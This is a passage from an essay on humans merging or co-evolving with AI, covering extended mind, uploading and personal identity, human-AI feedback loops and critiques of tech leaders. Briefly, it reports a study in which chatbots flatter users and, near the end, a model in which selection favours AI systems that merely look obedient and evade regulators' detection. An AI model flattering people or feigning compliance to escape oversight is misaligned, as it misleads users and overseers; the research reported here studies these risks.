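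A chatbot's maker could leave every stored fact alone and still change which facts the system brings up, what it recommends and how it argues. That is closer to altering Inga's habits of thought than to altering one of her memories. Clark and Chalmers reply to worries about tampering that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too, and that the mere possibility doesn't stop her having beliefs. This reply works for rare events, but companies routinely revise their software, so chatbot users should expect changes.

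If Otto responds by keeping his distance and checking the answers, the chatbot is a tool and he hasn't merged with it. If he goes on trusting it, its maker has altered part of him overnight, and Clark and Chalmers' own remark about interference suggests that the maker should have asked him first. A model that ran on Otto's own computer and changed only when he agreed would be a much better candidate for part of his mind. Anyone who claims that chatbots already extend the self has reason to want such a model, whatever the further dangers of losing control to a device.

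The thesis also supports Kurzweil only up to a point. Clark, as quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, has held that when thinking extends into the surroundings, the living organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". The same review questions whether this has to be so, and considers systems in which a machine is at the centre and its processing extends into people. Kurzweil's figures suggest such a system. His ratio of a thousand to one implies that the cloud would supply 99.9 percent of a mind's capacity, and it would then be odd to call the brain the most active element. The brain might still set the aims, as Licklider hoped people would, but the fact that it was there first wouldn't guarantee that.

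### Schneider's two worries

Clark and Chalmers allow that experience may depend only on what happens inside the head. Otto's experiences were never in his notebook, so nothing he writes down or loses puts his existence at risk, though replacing parts of the brain might.

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises two worries about merging with AI in "You Won't Survive a Merger with AI", a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019). The first is that if AI cannot be conscious, someone who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with microchips would stop having experiences. What remained would be what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves like the person but feels nothing. The second is that even if chips can support consciousness, the conscious being that remains after enough changes might be somebody else.

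In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider illustrates the second worry with an example that starts out sounding ordinary. A person gets a chip to improve working memory, years later another to connect to the internet, and so on, with no obvious point at which the original person is gone. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* calls the danger that replacing too much of the brain kills its owner "brain drain". The title of the Nautilus article makes a stronger claim than the article itself, in which Schneider argues only that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it.

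Whether a person would survive merging with AI depends on what a person is, and Schneider sets out the main theories. On one, a person is essentially a body and brain. On another, a person is a psychological configuration that includes memories and the ability to reflect on oneself. Kurzweil holds a version of this second theory, which Schneider calls patternism. Kurzweil points out that even long-lived neurons replace all their molecules within about a month, and he compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which stays even though the water is always changing. If he is right, silicon could in principle carry a person's pattern as well as flesh does.

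### One per cent at a time

Suppose a surgeon replaces one per cent of a patient's brain with chips every month. Each chip receives and sends the same signals as the tissue it replaces, so the patient talks and behaves exactly as before. After the first month, nearly everyone would say that the patient was alive and well, but after eight years and four months there is no living brain left.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) uses a case like this against Schneider's first worry. He sees three possibilities: consciousness might vanish suddenly at one step, fade over many steps, or stay throughout.

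The first possibility is sudden loss, in which the patient is fully conscious after month 61 and feels nothing after month 62. The surgeon could have replaced that month's one per cent of the brain in ten smaller pieces. We could then ask which piece made the difference, divide that piece into ten, and repeat. One per cent of a human brain is several hundred million neurons, so about nine rounds would reach a single neuron. Either the loss is gradual after all, or a person's entire experience depends on one neuron, which is very hard to believe.

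If consciousness fades, then around month 50 the patient might see only in black and white, or still hear but no longer see. Yet every chip does what the old tissue did, so the patient would still describe the red of a sunset and sincerely report that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious, clear-thinking person could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that full consciousness would most likely last through the whole replacement.

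A biological theorist, who holds that only living things can be conscious, can resist Chalmers' argument. By month 50, chips do half the processing that leads to the patient's reports, and reports from a system designed to behave as before are weak evidence that it still feels as before. People can also be badly wrong about what they experience. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they can see. But those patients' thinking is impaired as well as their sight, while the patient in Chalmers' case reasons normally. Chalmers' argument seems stronger here, provided that chips can copy everything that matters about a neuron. He assumes they can, but nobody has demonstrated this for a human brain.

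Chalmers's argument shows that consciousness probably survives the replacement of brain parts by exact duplicates. But Kurzweil's virtual neurons are supposed to add new layers rather than duplicate existing parts, and to make possible thoughts that no human brain has had. Because the argument starts from unchanged behavior, it has little bearing on those additions.

The second worry needs a separate answer, because the patient could be conscious at month 100 and yet be a different person. On the bodily view, a person lasts as long as enough of the brain does. Parfit (1993) describes one version, due to the philosopher Peter Unger, on which what matters is that enough of the brain continues to exist to support minimal psychological functioning. The patient would then survive the early months and be gone by the last, though no single month's change looks like a death. Defenders of the view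 must also explain why a person survives when the brain replaces its own molecules every month but not when a surgeon replaces its cells. Perhaps the reason is that living tissue renews itself as part of one organism and a chip does not, but it is unclear why a person's survival should depend on that difference if thought and feeling continue.

On the pattern view, the patient survives all hundred months, because the pattern never changes. This is the transhumanists' best case, and a good one. But the same view can also count against the merge that Kurzweil wants. Schneider notes that on psychological theories an enhancement must preserve the person's overall configuration. A patient who kept the same memory, interests and habits of reasoning would meet that requirement, but one whose mind had grown a millionfold might remember being the earlier person only about as well as an adult remembers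 being two years old, or much less well. Adults do count as the same people as the toddlers they were, so growth alone doesn't rule out survival, but the scale and speed of this change together make the comparison doubtful.

Parfit would have said that the question of exactly when the patient stops existing may have no answer and need not worry anyone. His reasons are clearer in cases that involve a copy.

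### A copy made while the original lives

Schneider borrows her example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him to an android body. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new existence, but when the doctor tells him he can get up, he is still in his old, dying body. The android has his memories and takes his name and possessions, and the original Jake goes to live out his days on the moon.

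The bodily view leads to the obvious conclusion that the man on the moon is Jake and the android is somebody else. Patternism implies that both are Jake, since both have his pattern, but they are two people and Jake was one. Schneider therefore argues that having the right pattern cannot be enough to make someone the same person. A patternist can add the requirement that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time, which Jake did when he walked out of the scanner and the android did not. But a company that admitted this could no longer sell its customers immortality, because the copy would only be a replacement for them.

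Chalmers makes the same point against uploads that destroy the brain. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, and it is natural to think that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn him into Dave. Some philosophers accept that it could, because they think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were gone. Many find this unacceptable because it makes a person's survival depend on what happens to someone else. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

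The hundred-month operation better meets the requirement of an unbroken path, at least if the chips sit inside the skull, because each new part joins a working brain and takes over its share of one continuous stream of thought. But the surgeon could do all hundred steps in an hour, or in a second, and at some speed the operation becomes hard to tell from destroying the brain and starting up a copy. Anyone who thinks a person would survive the slow version but not the fast one has to say how fast is too fast. One possible answer is that the old and new parts must have time to work together, which would put the limit somewhere near the speed of thought, but the case doesn't establish this, so it remains a guess about what matters.

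The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people were wrong to focus on whether they would remain the same person. *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, from his book *Reasons and Persons*, begins with a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact living replica. In a later version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart. He can talk to the replica on Mars, and he learns that he will die within days (passages collected by the University of Notre Dame). The replica comforts him by promising to look after his children and finish the book he had planned (Parfit 1987). Parfit thinks the dying man should accept this comfort, and that his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, even though the replica is not him.

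Parfit argues for this claim with a different case, in which his body is fatally injured and surgeons transplant one half of his brain into each of his two brothers, whose own brains are beyond saving. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet if only one half had survived, most people would say that he had lived, and two successful transplants are hardly as bad as death. Parfit concludes that his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Since that relation isn't identity, identity is not what matters. Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, calls the relation that does matter by its standard name, Relation R, and gives its standard definition, which is psychological connectedness and continuity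 "with the right kind of cause".

Much then depends on which causes are the right kind. Parfit thought that any cause would do, even a scanner. On that view, the patient at month 100 and the android with Jake's memories both have what matters. But he acknowledged in 1993 that the case of the divided brain neither needs nor supports this further claim. In that case, each brother wakes up with half of the original person's living brain. A reader can therefore agree that identity isn't what matters and still think that a digital copy, which inherits no brain, lacks what does matter.

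Parfit's view consoles some people more than others. It can comfort a father who mainly fears that his children will have nobody to look after them. It offers less to someone who wants to feel next summer's sun and knows, while talking to the copy, that the copy will feel it instead. For that person, a slow replacement that keeps one stream of experience going is a much better option than a scan, which is more like leaving a very capable heir.

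### Would it be the end of the species?

Even if every upload succeeded and each person lived on, Torres would object that no humans were left, because Torres counts uploads as a new species. A *Truthdig* essay calls the wish for such a world "pro-extinctionist", which it defines as the claim that humanity should die out and be replaced by some form of posthuman.

Torres grants that tools have always changed people. Early humans who scraped meat from bones with stone blades were already crude cyborgs, and so are people with pacemakers, cochlear implants, or electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease. Torres distinguishes technologies that improve human life as it is from those that would turn people into something else. On this view, a memory chip for someone with Alzheimer's disease would be welcome but an upload would not, even if many small, popular steps led from one to the other. The distinction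 is blurry, but it can still be useful, like the distinction between a child and an adult.

Kurzweil replies that nothing human would be lost. He told *Fortune* that expanding how people think is "the definition of humans", which would make an expanded mind more human than ever. This does not adequately answer Torres. If whatever expands human thinking counts as human, then machines that people had built and that carried on their science might count too, even with nobody left alive. Moravec was happy to call such machines descendants. People who fear extinction mean something more specific by "human", and redefining the word does not address their fear.

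A better reply for the transhumanist is that one species can give way to another without anyone dying. Torres counts *Homo habilis*, the toolmaker, among our ancestors. If that is right, the species disappeared at least partly by turning into later ones, and few people regard this as a catastrophe. Extinction is usually terrible because individuals die and nobody comes after them, and a successful merge would involve neither. Torres can answer that nobody planned the end of *Homo habilis* or decided who would be included, and that the change took a very long time. These are strong objections to how a merge might happen, but they would not apply if people entered it slowly and freely while others stayed as they were. In that case, humanity would not be extinct anyway.

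The reply fails, though, if uploading only makes copies. Uploading everyone would then mean that everyone had died, which would be extinction. Schneider mentions that people who believe the self is an illusion might not mind. They could still want to add superintelligence to the universe and might be content to have it as a successor. They are entitled to that hope for themselves, but it gives no one else a reason to upload.

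Torres also suspects that Altman sees AI as humanity's next generation, so that its replacing us would be no stranger than children outliving their parents. The evidence for this is thin. It consists of two comments in which Altman likened humans to AI but did not say that AI should replace humanity: a remark that training a human also takes a lot of energy, and a post calling himself and his readers "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for chatbots that string words together by probability.

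### Would people remain separate?

Torres expects the blurring of boundaries between uploaded people to end in a single "hive mind". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes debates about superintelligence for focusing on whether power will be spread among individuals or held at the centre, and leaving out the possibility that people will use the technology to merge into fewer individuals. Its examples come mostly from fiction. In Greg Egan's story "Closer", two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and become one being. In a novel by J. G. Ballard, the hero sets out to absorb a whole town, and the essayist imagines the process ending with one person left to face all the machines.

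Fiction is weak evidence about what people would choose, but the problem is real, and the extended mind makes it easier to see. Otto's notebook belongs only to him, but if a chatbot counts as part of each regular user's mind, the same model is part of many millions of minds at once. Kurzweil's cloud would raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since two people whose extra layers of neocortex ran on the same system might share more in the cloud than they kept separate in their brains.

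Two people can share part of a mind without becoming one person. Clark and Chalmers suggest that in an unusually close couple, one partner's memory may serve the other as the notebook serves Otto, but the partners are still two people because each has experiences and aims the other lacks. A transhumanist can say that merged people would also keep their own experiences and aims, and would share memories when they chose to, as they now share photographs. Kurzweil seems to picture something like this. He told Science Friday that people would be able to shift their awareness between their own brains and the cloud, which sounds as if they would remain separate people.

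The reply is convincing as long as the sharing stays occasional and either side can stop. If two minds shared everything all the time, they would soon become indistinguishable, which would be Parfit's division in reverse. Parfit would presumably say that this need not be as bad as death, since much of each person would continue in the result. How much would depend on how alike they were to begin with. Two people who loved each other and wanted the same things might lose little by fusing, while someone who fused with a million strangers would contribute about a millionth of the result.

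## Co-evolution as change on both sides

In a milder vision, people and AI stay separate and keep adapting to each other. This needs no surgery and raises no doubt about whether anyone would survive it. Altman described the process in 2017, writing that AIs "affect, effect, and infect us, and then we improve the AI". He also wrote that the algorithms behind phones and social media optimize for whatever their creators tell them to, but in ways no human could work out.

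OpenAI later made co-evolution part of its case for releasing products in stages. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and regulate. Gradual release also "allows for society and AI to co-evolve" and lets people decide collectively what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI planned to learn from each weaker system before building a stronger one, and promised to change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits.

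This argument is reasonable, because people discover many of a technology's faults only by using it. But it assumes that society learns about as fast as companies release new systems. In a later essay, *Three Observations*, Altman gave the same reason for launching products "early and often". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". This makes co-evolution sound like something society can be relied on to do, rather than something that careful release would make possible, as it was in 2023.

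The June 2026 plan is more cautious. Altman and Pachocki justify a possible slowdown as a way for society's resilience to "keep pace", and so concede that it might not. They also expect AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, in tandem with human researchers. People and AI would then share the work that Altman describes as "then we improve the AI".

In *Genesis* (2024), Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt use "co-evolution" in a more physical sense, closer to merging with AI through implants than to OpenAI's gradual releases. They ask whether humans should become more like AI or AI more like humans, and they consider brain interfaces and genetic engineering as ways to make humans more like AI. They are wary of changing humans this way, partly because changing only some people could split humanity into unequal species.

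### The loop between choices and recommendations

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) uses "co-evolution" in Altman's loose sense. It concentrates on recommenders, the systems that suggest videos, products, routes or, for chatbots, text. A company trains its recommender on users' choices, and the new recommendations influence what users choose next, which becomes data for the next round of training.

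Librarians and television advertisements also influenced what people chose, but Pedreschi and colleagues think recommenders differ because they are on every platform, persuade by personalising, record both the suggestion and the response, retrain quickly with little human oversight, and connect huge numbers of users and products. For example, a streaming service can record within minutes that a viewer has abandoned a recommended film, while a librarian might never find out that a recommended book was dull.

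The results can surprise everyone involved. In 2017, navigation apps gave each driver sensible advice to leave congested highways, but together the drivers filled the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Online shops can also affect individuals and the group differently. A recommender based on what other customers bought may lead each shopper to try a wider range of products while making everyone's purchases more alike, because it keeps introducing people to the same popular items.

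A feedback loop can also distort the data a system relies on. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which software sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers find more crime there because they are looking there, and their reports go back into the software, which sends them again. Over time the simulated pattern of crime drifts away from the historical record. The outcome depends a good deal on the loop's design, and the researchers who built the simulation proposed a correction that made the software less likely to send officers back to a district as their discoveries there entered the data.

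There is less evidence about whole loops than these examples suggest. Outside researchers usually see what users chose but not what the platform had recommended just before, and they don't know how often the company retrains its system. Most studies therefore measure influence in only one direction. Pedreschi and colleagues want data that track recommendations, users' responses and retraining over successive rounds, but the platforms own nearly all such data.

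### Experiments on people and AI

Glickman and Sharot built a small feedback loop in the laboratory for *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. The network classified 65 percent of new sets as more sad.

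The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When the researchers trained it on labels that were accurate except for a three-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt without increasing it. When they used random labels with the same tilt, it classified every set of faces as sad. Random labels are unrelated to the faces, so the best available guess is always the more common label.

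Next, a new group judged the faces, saw the network's answer each time, and could then change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's, rose from about 51 percent "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61 percent in the last, so people were learning the bias and not merely deferring to the network. In a parallel version with humans in the network's place, the bias did not grow. People changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the network, compared with 11 percent of disagreements with another person.

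Both the AI's answers and its reputation contributed. The final figure was about 55 percent when the researchers presented the AI as a person, and nearly the same when they presented people as an AI. In another experiment, 100 participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked White men more often after seeing pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had shown White men in 85 percent of its pictures of financial managers.

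AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. When participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving right, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. They became more biased after working with a biased one. The two algorithms influenced them about equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

In the faces experiment, people influenced an AI, which then influenced people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the shifted answers, so the experiment shows only one turn of a loop. It does not show whether the bias would keep growing over many turns, and companies could interrupt the loop by checking their systems against the correct answers.

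Speech offers evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted conversation, with data running to April 2026, for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". They estimated how often speakers would have used each word without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words that had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

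An experiment with 496 people suggests that talking to a chatbot can cause such a change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

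Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the estimate, by 15 percent in science and technology podcasts and by 35 percent in a sample covering all subjects. By then the press and social media had made the word a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models were using it less than people do. Speakers may have avoided it on purpose, or they may have followed the newer models in using it less, as they had followed the older ones in using it more. Either way, this is one of the clearest cases of change on both sides, since people picked up a habit from OpenAI's models, which the company then changed. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed popular.

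AI can also adapt to people in ways that are bad for them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They found that leading chatbots often flatter their users, and that flattery made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. It also made people trust the chatbot more and prefer it. A company that trained its model on user ratings could therefore end up teaching it to flatter.

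### Who moves further

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose people's position on some question is x and the AI's is y. In each round, people move a fraction a of the way towards the AI, and the AI moves a fraction b of the way towards people. If the two fractions add up to less than one, the gap shrinks every round and they eventually meet at

(b·x + a·y) / (a + b),

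where x and y are the starting positions.

Suppose people start at 0 and the AI at 100, and in each round people close a = 0.3 of the remaining gap while the AI closes b = 0.1. After one round people are at 30 and the AI is at 90, and over many rounds they converge on 75. Both sides changed, so "co-evolution" is an accurate description, but people covered three-quarters of the distance. If the two fractions were swapped, they would converge on 25, and the description would be just as accurate. The side that adapts less has more influence over the outcome, and readers can't tell from the word "co-evolution" which side that is.

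The formula holds because the AI gives up one point for every three that people gain, so the meeting point depends only on the ratio of a to b. This matters for OpenAI's argument about gradual release. If both sides adapted ten times more slowly, with a = 0.03 and b = 0.01, halving the gap would take about 17 rounds instead of fewer than two, but they would still meet at 75. Extra time helps people keep more of their position only if they use it to change the ratio, for instance by passing a law that makes the company adjust its system, or by becoming harder to influence.

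It also complicates a hopeful argument about human nature. *Becoming human in the age of AI* proposes that the adaptability that let *Homo sapiens* thrive on every continent will shape our co-evolution with AI. That may well be true, and adaptability helps people live with whatever changes come. But in the model, a very adaptable species has a large *a*, so it does most of the moving.

People can benefit from moving further than the AI does, as the participants who learned from the accurate dot-counting algorithm did. When the AI is right on a question of fact, people would want it to keep its answer, as they would with a calculator. The ratio matters most on questions about what people value or how they want to live, where the AI has no correct answer to keep.

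The model leaves out a lot. In the faces experiment, the network went past people's 53 percent to 65 percent, which averaging cannot produce. The network stayed fixed after training, so b was zero and only people could move. Speakers overshot in the other direction when they dropped "delve". An AI company can also choose a new y, whatever its users have been doing.

The numbers are also unbalanced. A few AI systems talk with an enormous number of people, so Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to a hub with spokes. They simulated a social network in which one speaker never gives up a favourite word. The word spread much further when that speaker was a well-connected hub than when it was an ordinary member, and it even reached people who had never dealt with the hub. So an AI's b may be small for any one user even if the AI responds to its users as a whole.

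### Could people and AI become one individual?

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg make a much stronger proposal, that humans and AI could come to function as "an integrated evolutionary individual", meaning a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Bownds (2025) reprints the opening of their *PNAS* article in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. Such units have merged before. The complex cells of plants and animals began when two microbes joined and one became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

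The members of a unit of this kind must vary, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. If some of the variation then affects how many offspring they leave, natural selection follows. People meet all three conditions, AI systems meet some, and human-AI pairs meet fewer.

| Condition | People | Today's AI | A person and an AI as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Met | Met: models and personal settings differ | Met: people use different systems in different ways |
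| Reproduction | Met | Disputed: companies copy and update models | Not met: the pair has no offspring pair |
| Heredity | Met, through genes and upbringing | Partly: new versions keep earlier improvements | Barely: some parents pass on devices, apps and accounts |
| Effect on number of offspring | Met | Popular models get more copies | Plausible, through partner choice and health, but selection on the pair is hypothetical |

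Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks society could supply the missing conditions quite easily, with just a rule that everyone carries an AI device and that parents copy their device's contents onto a new one for each child. Human and AI would then reproduce together, and children would inherit a version of their parents' AI along with their genes.

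The paper reports an experiment with bacteria that shows how an outside rule can make a community's success matter as well as the success of each strain in it. The researchers put equal amounts of a red strain and a green strain, which together look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they removed the 30 communities furthest from yellow and used samples of the rest to start new ones. The green strain grows faster, and it took over every time the researchers chose communities at random. When they selected for yellow, the mixed communities survived through 35 cycles.

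The experimenters supplied that rule, and no society has adopted Rainey's. Selection on such pairs would also take many generations to have much effect, and human generations are long. An AI system may go through dozens of versions while a child grows up, so a parent's old software would be of little use, though a record of how the family had used it might still be useful. Rainey worried more about who would write the rule than about how long selection would take, since a state or a religious group could alter what parents passed on.

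Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, classifies current chatbots as things that persist and change without reproducing. Their makers retrain them and keep the improvements, much as Lamarck thought animals passed on traits they acquired in life. Chatbots can still affect human evolution by changing the conditions under which people find partners and raise children. *Cognition spaces* (2026) likewise calls today's change directed adaptation, which could become Darwinian co-evolution if AI gained real agency and evolved on its own.

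Rainey's most plausible example involves companies instead of families. Firms vary and compete but don't normally reproduce. If a firm's routines, training and decisions were all stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and run a firm much like the first. Competition would favour the combinations of AI and staff that copied themselves best, and firms would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI. This would require no genetic change and could happen within a few years.

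Individuals that become parts of a larger individual usually lose their independence. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the "informational hub". In it, Hochberg says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more stable forms of life. But a stable whole can still be bad for its parts, and Rainey warns in a 2026 article that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

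Even if humans and AI became a single evolutionary individual, it might not have a mind of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, replies to Rainey and Hochberg that an evolutionary individual would need some further organisation to count as a cognitive one. So Rainey and Hochberg's proposal, if correct, would not by itself produce the joining of minds that Altman and Kurzweil hope for.

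### Would selection favour AI that helps people?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to test Butler's idea that dependence on people would keep machines kind. Unlike Rainey, they count an AI model as reproducing each time a copy is deployed. AI models vary through training and compete for computing power, so the types that spread fastest become common whether or not they have any desire to spread.

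In the model, each copy of an AI either spends some of its resources helping people or spends them all on making more copies. Helping looks like a losing strategy because, if people grow richer or more numerous as a result, every AI lineage can benefit, including those that didn't help.

Helpfulness can survive selection because AI systems risk failing all at once. Copies of one model share the same software and data centres, so a single fault may disable thousands of them. If people choose to restart the systems that have served them well, a helpful lineage recovers, while a selfish one may not. Helping is then a slight disadvantage in ordinary times but an advantage after a disaster, so selection can favour a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour over either alone.

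Selection favours AIs that help people only if people can tell which systems helped them and the systems need people to restart them. If people judge too inaccurately, selection favours not helping, even among AIs that can't restart themselves. If AIs can restart themselves well enough, selection also favours not helping, even if people judge perfectly. People may also stop judging, because checking AI systems takes effort and those who skip it still benefit. Even where some helping survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from shrinking.

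These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed AI lineages evolving this way over many generations. The model is most useful as a correction to Butler. Being needed gives people some protection, but it gives AIs a reason to help people only if people reward the AIs that do.

### Company decisions and the language of nature

Critics can object that "co-evolution" makes corporate decisions sound like natural events. Monarch butterflies and milkweed evolved together without anyone planning it, whereas OpenAI decides when to release a model, what to train it on and which behavior to reward, and it could decide differently. Saying that society and AI "co-evolve" leaves out the developer who makes these choices, although Altman writes in his own essay that algorithms pursue what their creators tell them to.

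The futurist John Smart goes further than OpenAI in this direction. In his contribution to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Ultimate Team-Up*, he calls AI a "new, natural, network layer of life" and describes the change as a chrysalis, not a cage. He also writes that "we are domesticating our machines" and retiring those that don't live well with us. The comparison with domestication is a good one because breeders, like AI makers, choose what to keep. But a farmer who bred a calmer dog usually had to live with it, while most people who live with a chatbot have no part in deciding which version its maker keeps.

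Defenders can reply that people do shape AI. Their writing trains it, their choices and ratings steer later versions, and they can stop using a product they dislike. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI promised users a lot of discretion within wide limits that society would agree on. The history of "delve" shows that a company will change its model after the public notices a fault. Law can do more, since it can forbid a design whether or not users like it. Even Smart's optimism rests partly on such pressure, because he expects people to run personal AIs that they control and that can counter large central ones.

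This reply is right that companies don't decide everything, but they have more influence over AI than users do. A user's rating is one among millions, and the company chooses what the ratings are for. People also can't push back against an influence they haven't noticed. Only 3 percent of participants in the vocabulary experiment noticed the chatbot's odd choice of words, and people who worked with the biased dot-counting algorithm underestimated how much it had changed them. By contrast, speakers could turn against "delve" because journalists had pointed it out.

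Law could address influences that individuals miss, but only if someone outside the companies can measure them. Pedreschi and colleagues hope that the European Union's Digital Services Act will give independent researchers access to platform data, though they were unsure how it would work in practice. They also want governments to spread ownership of "the means of recommendation" across many smaller firms and society at large. Lo and Zhao warn that if regulators punish bad behavior heavily but can't detect it reliably, selection may favor systems that are good at looking obedient. In their model, penalties produce real compliance only when they are strong enough to remove the advantage of selfish behavior but not so strong that evasion becomes the better strategy.

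## The charge that these visions serve their promoters

The companies whose decisions shape AI would also sell most forms of the merge. Several critics think this is why the companies' leaders keep predicting a merge, or at least a reason to be wary of their predictions.

### Who would own a digital mind?

In the 2026 essay in *The Nation*, Torres asks who would own the computers that uploaded minds run on, and who would be allowed to join: "Billionaires and poor people alike?" Torres answers, "Obviously not." Torres expects technology billionaires to keep a digital afterlife to themselves because they already live in gated communities, have bunkers and hope to leave for Mars.

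Torres draws on the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, whose book *Survival of the Richest* (2022) treats uploading as a way for billionaires to escape a world they are wrecking. Rushkoff opens the book with a meeting at which five very rich men asked him how to survive a collapse of society. One of them had nearly finished his bunker and wanted to know how he would control his guards once money was worthless.

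Torres's objection about ownership is strong. An uploaded person would depend on the computer's owner to keep having experiences. The owner could raise the fee, slow the mind down, copy it or switch it off. If the owner went bankrupt, the person might stop existing. A law could treat deleting a mind as killing a person, but a government would have to pass it and be able to enforce it before anyone was uploaded.

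The prediction about access is weaker, because technology companies usually make money by giving more people access. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, by Torres's own figures. Uploading might still be too expensive for most people for a long time, since an uploaded mind would need computing power for as long as it ran. That would be bad, but it could happen without anyone wanting to exclude the poor.

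Torres also complains that the industry is pushing everyone towards a merge "whether you and I want this or not", which seems to conflict with the claim that the rich will keep it for themselves. The two complaints are consistent if they concern different kinds of merge, with most people coming to depend on chatbots and a few being uploaded. Wider access wouldn't solve the problem of ownership in either case, because it would mean more people living on a company's terms.

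Uploading is a poor way to escape a collapsing society, as Rushkoff's own story helps to show. The man with the bunker was worried about his guards. If he were uploaded, he would need guards as well as electricians, chip makers and a working power grid. Someone might still want to upload as a means of escape, however.

Altman himself once voiced the democratic part of the complaint. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes him as saying that if he weren't involved, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

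### The ideology behind the companies

Other critics focus on the beliefs of technology leaders. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru gave the name TESCREAL to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. They argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the race to build AGI. They also accuse companies of using talk of safety and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

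In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) uses the investor Peter Thiel to illustrate the link. When a *New York Times* columnist asked him in June 2025 whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes. He added that he wanted technology to transform people's hearts and minds as well as their bodies. Torres compares this with the eugenicists' wish to favour certain groups within the species.

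The comparison with eugenics is most useful for asking who decides what counts as an improvement. It is less apt for methods, because eugenicists had people sterilised by force, whereas Thiel was talking about people who want to be changed. An idea's origins also don't settle whether it is true. Thiel's investments may be more relevant than the origins of his ideas. According to Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink raises fresh cash at $9 billion valuation, Semafor reports* (2025), his Founders Fund led an earlier $280 million investment in Neuralink.

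The science journalist Adam Becker argues more broadly in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that dreams of salvation through technology let billionaires present the growth of their businesses as a moral duty and treat political problems as engineering problems. An extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2025) makes the related complaint that such people neglect real present problems because they are busy with imaginary future ones.

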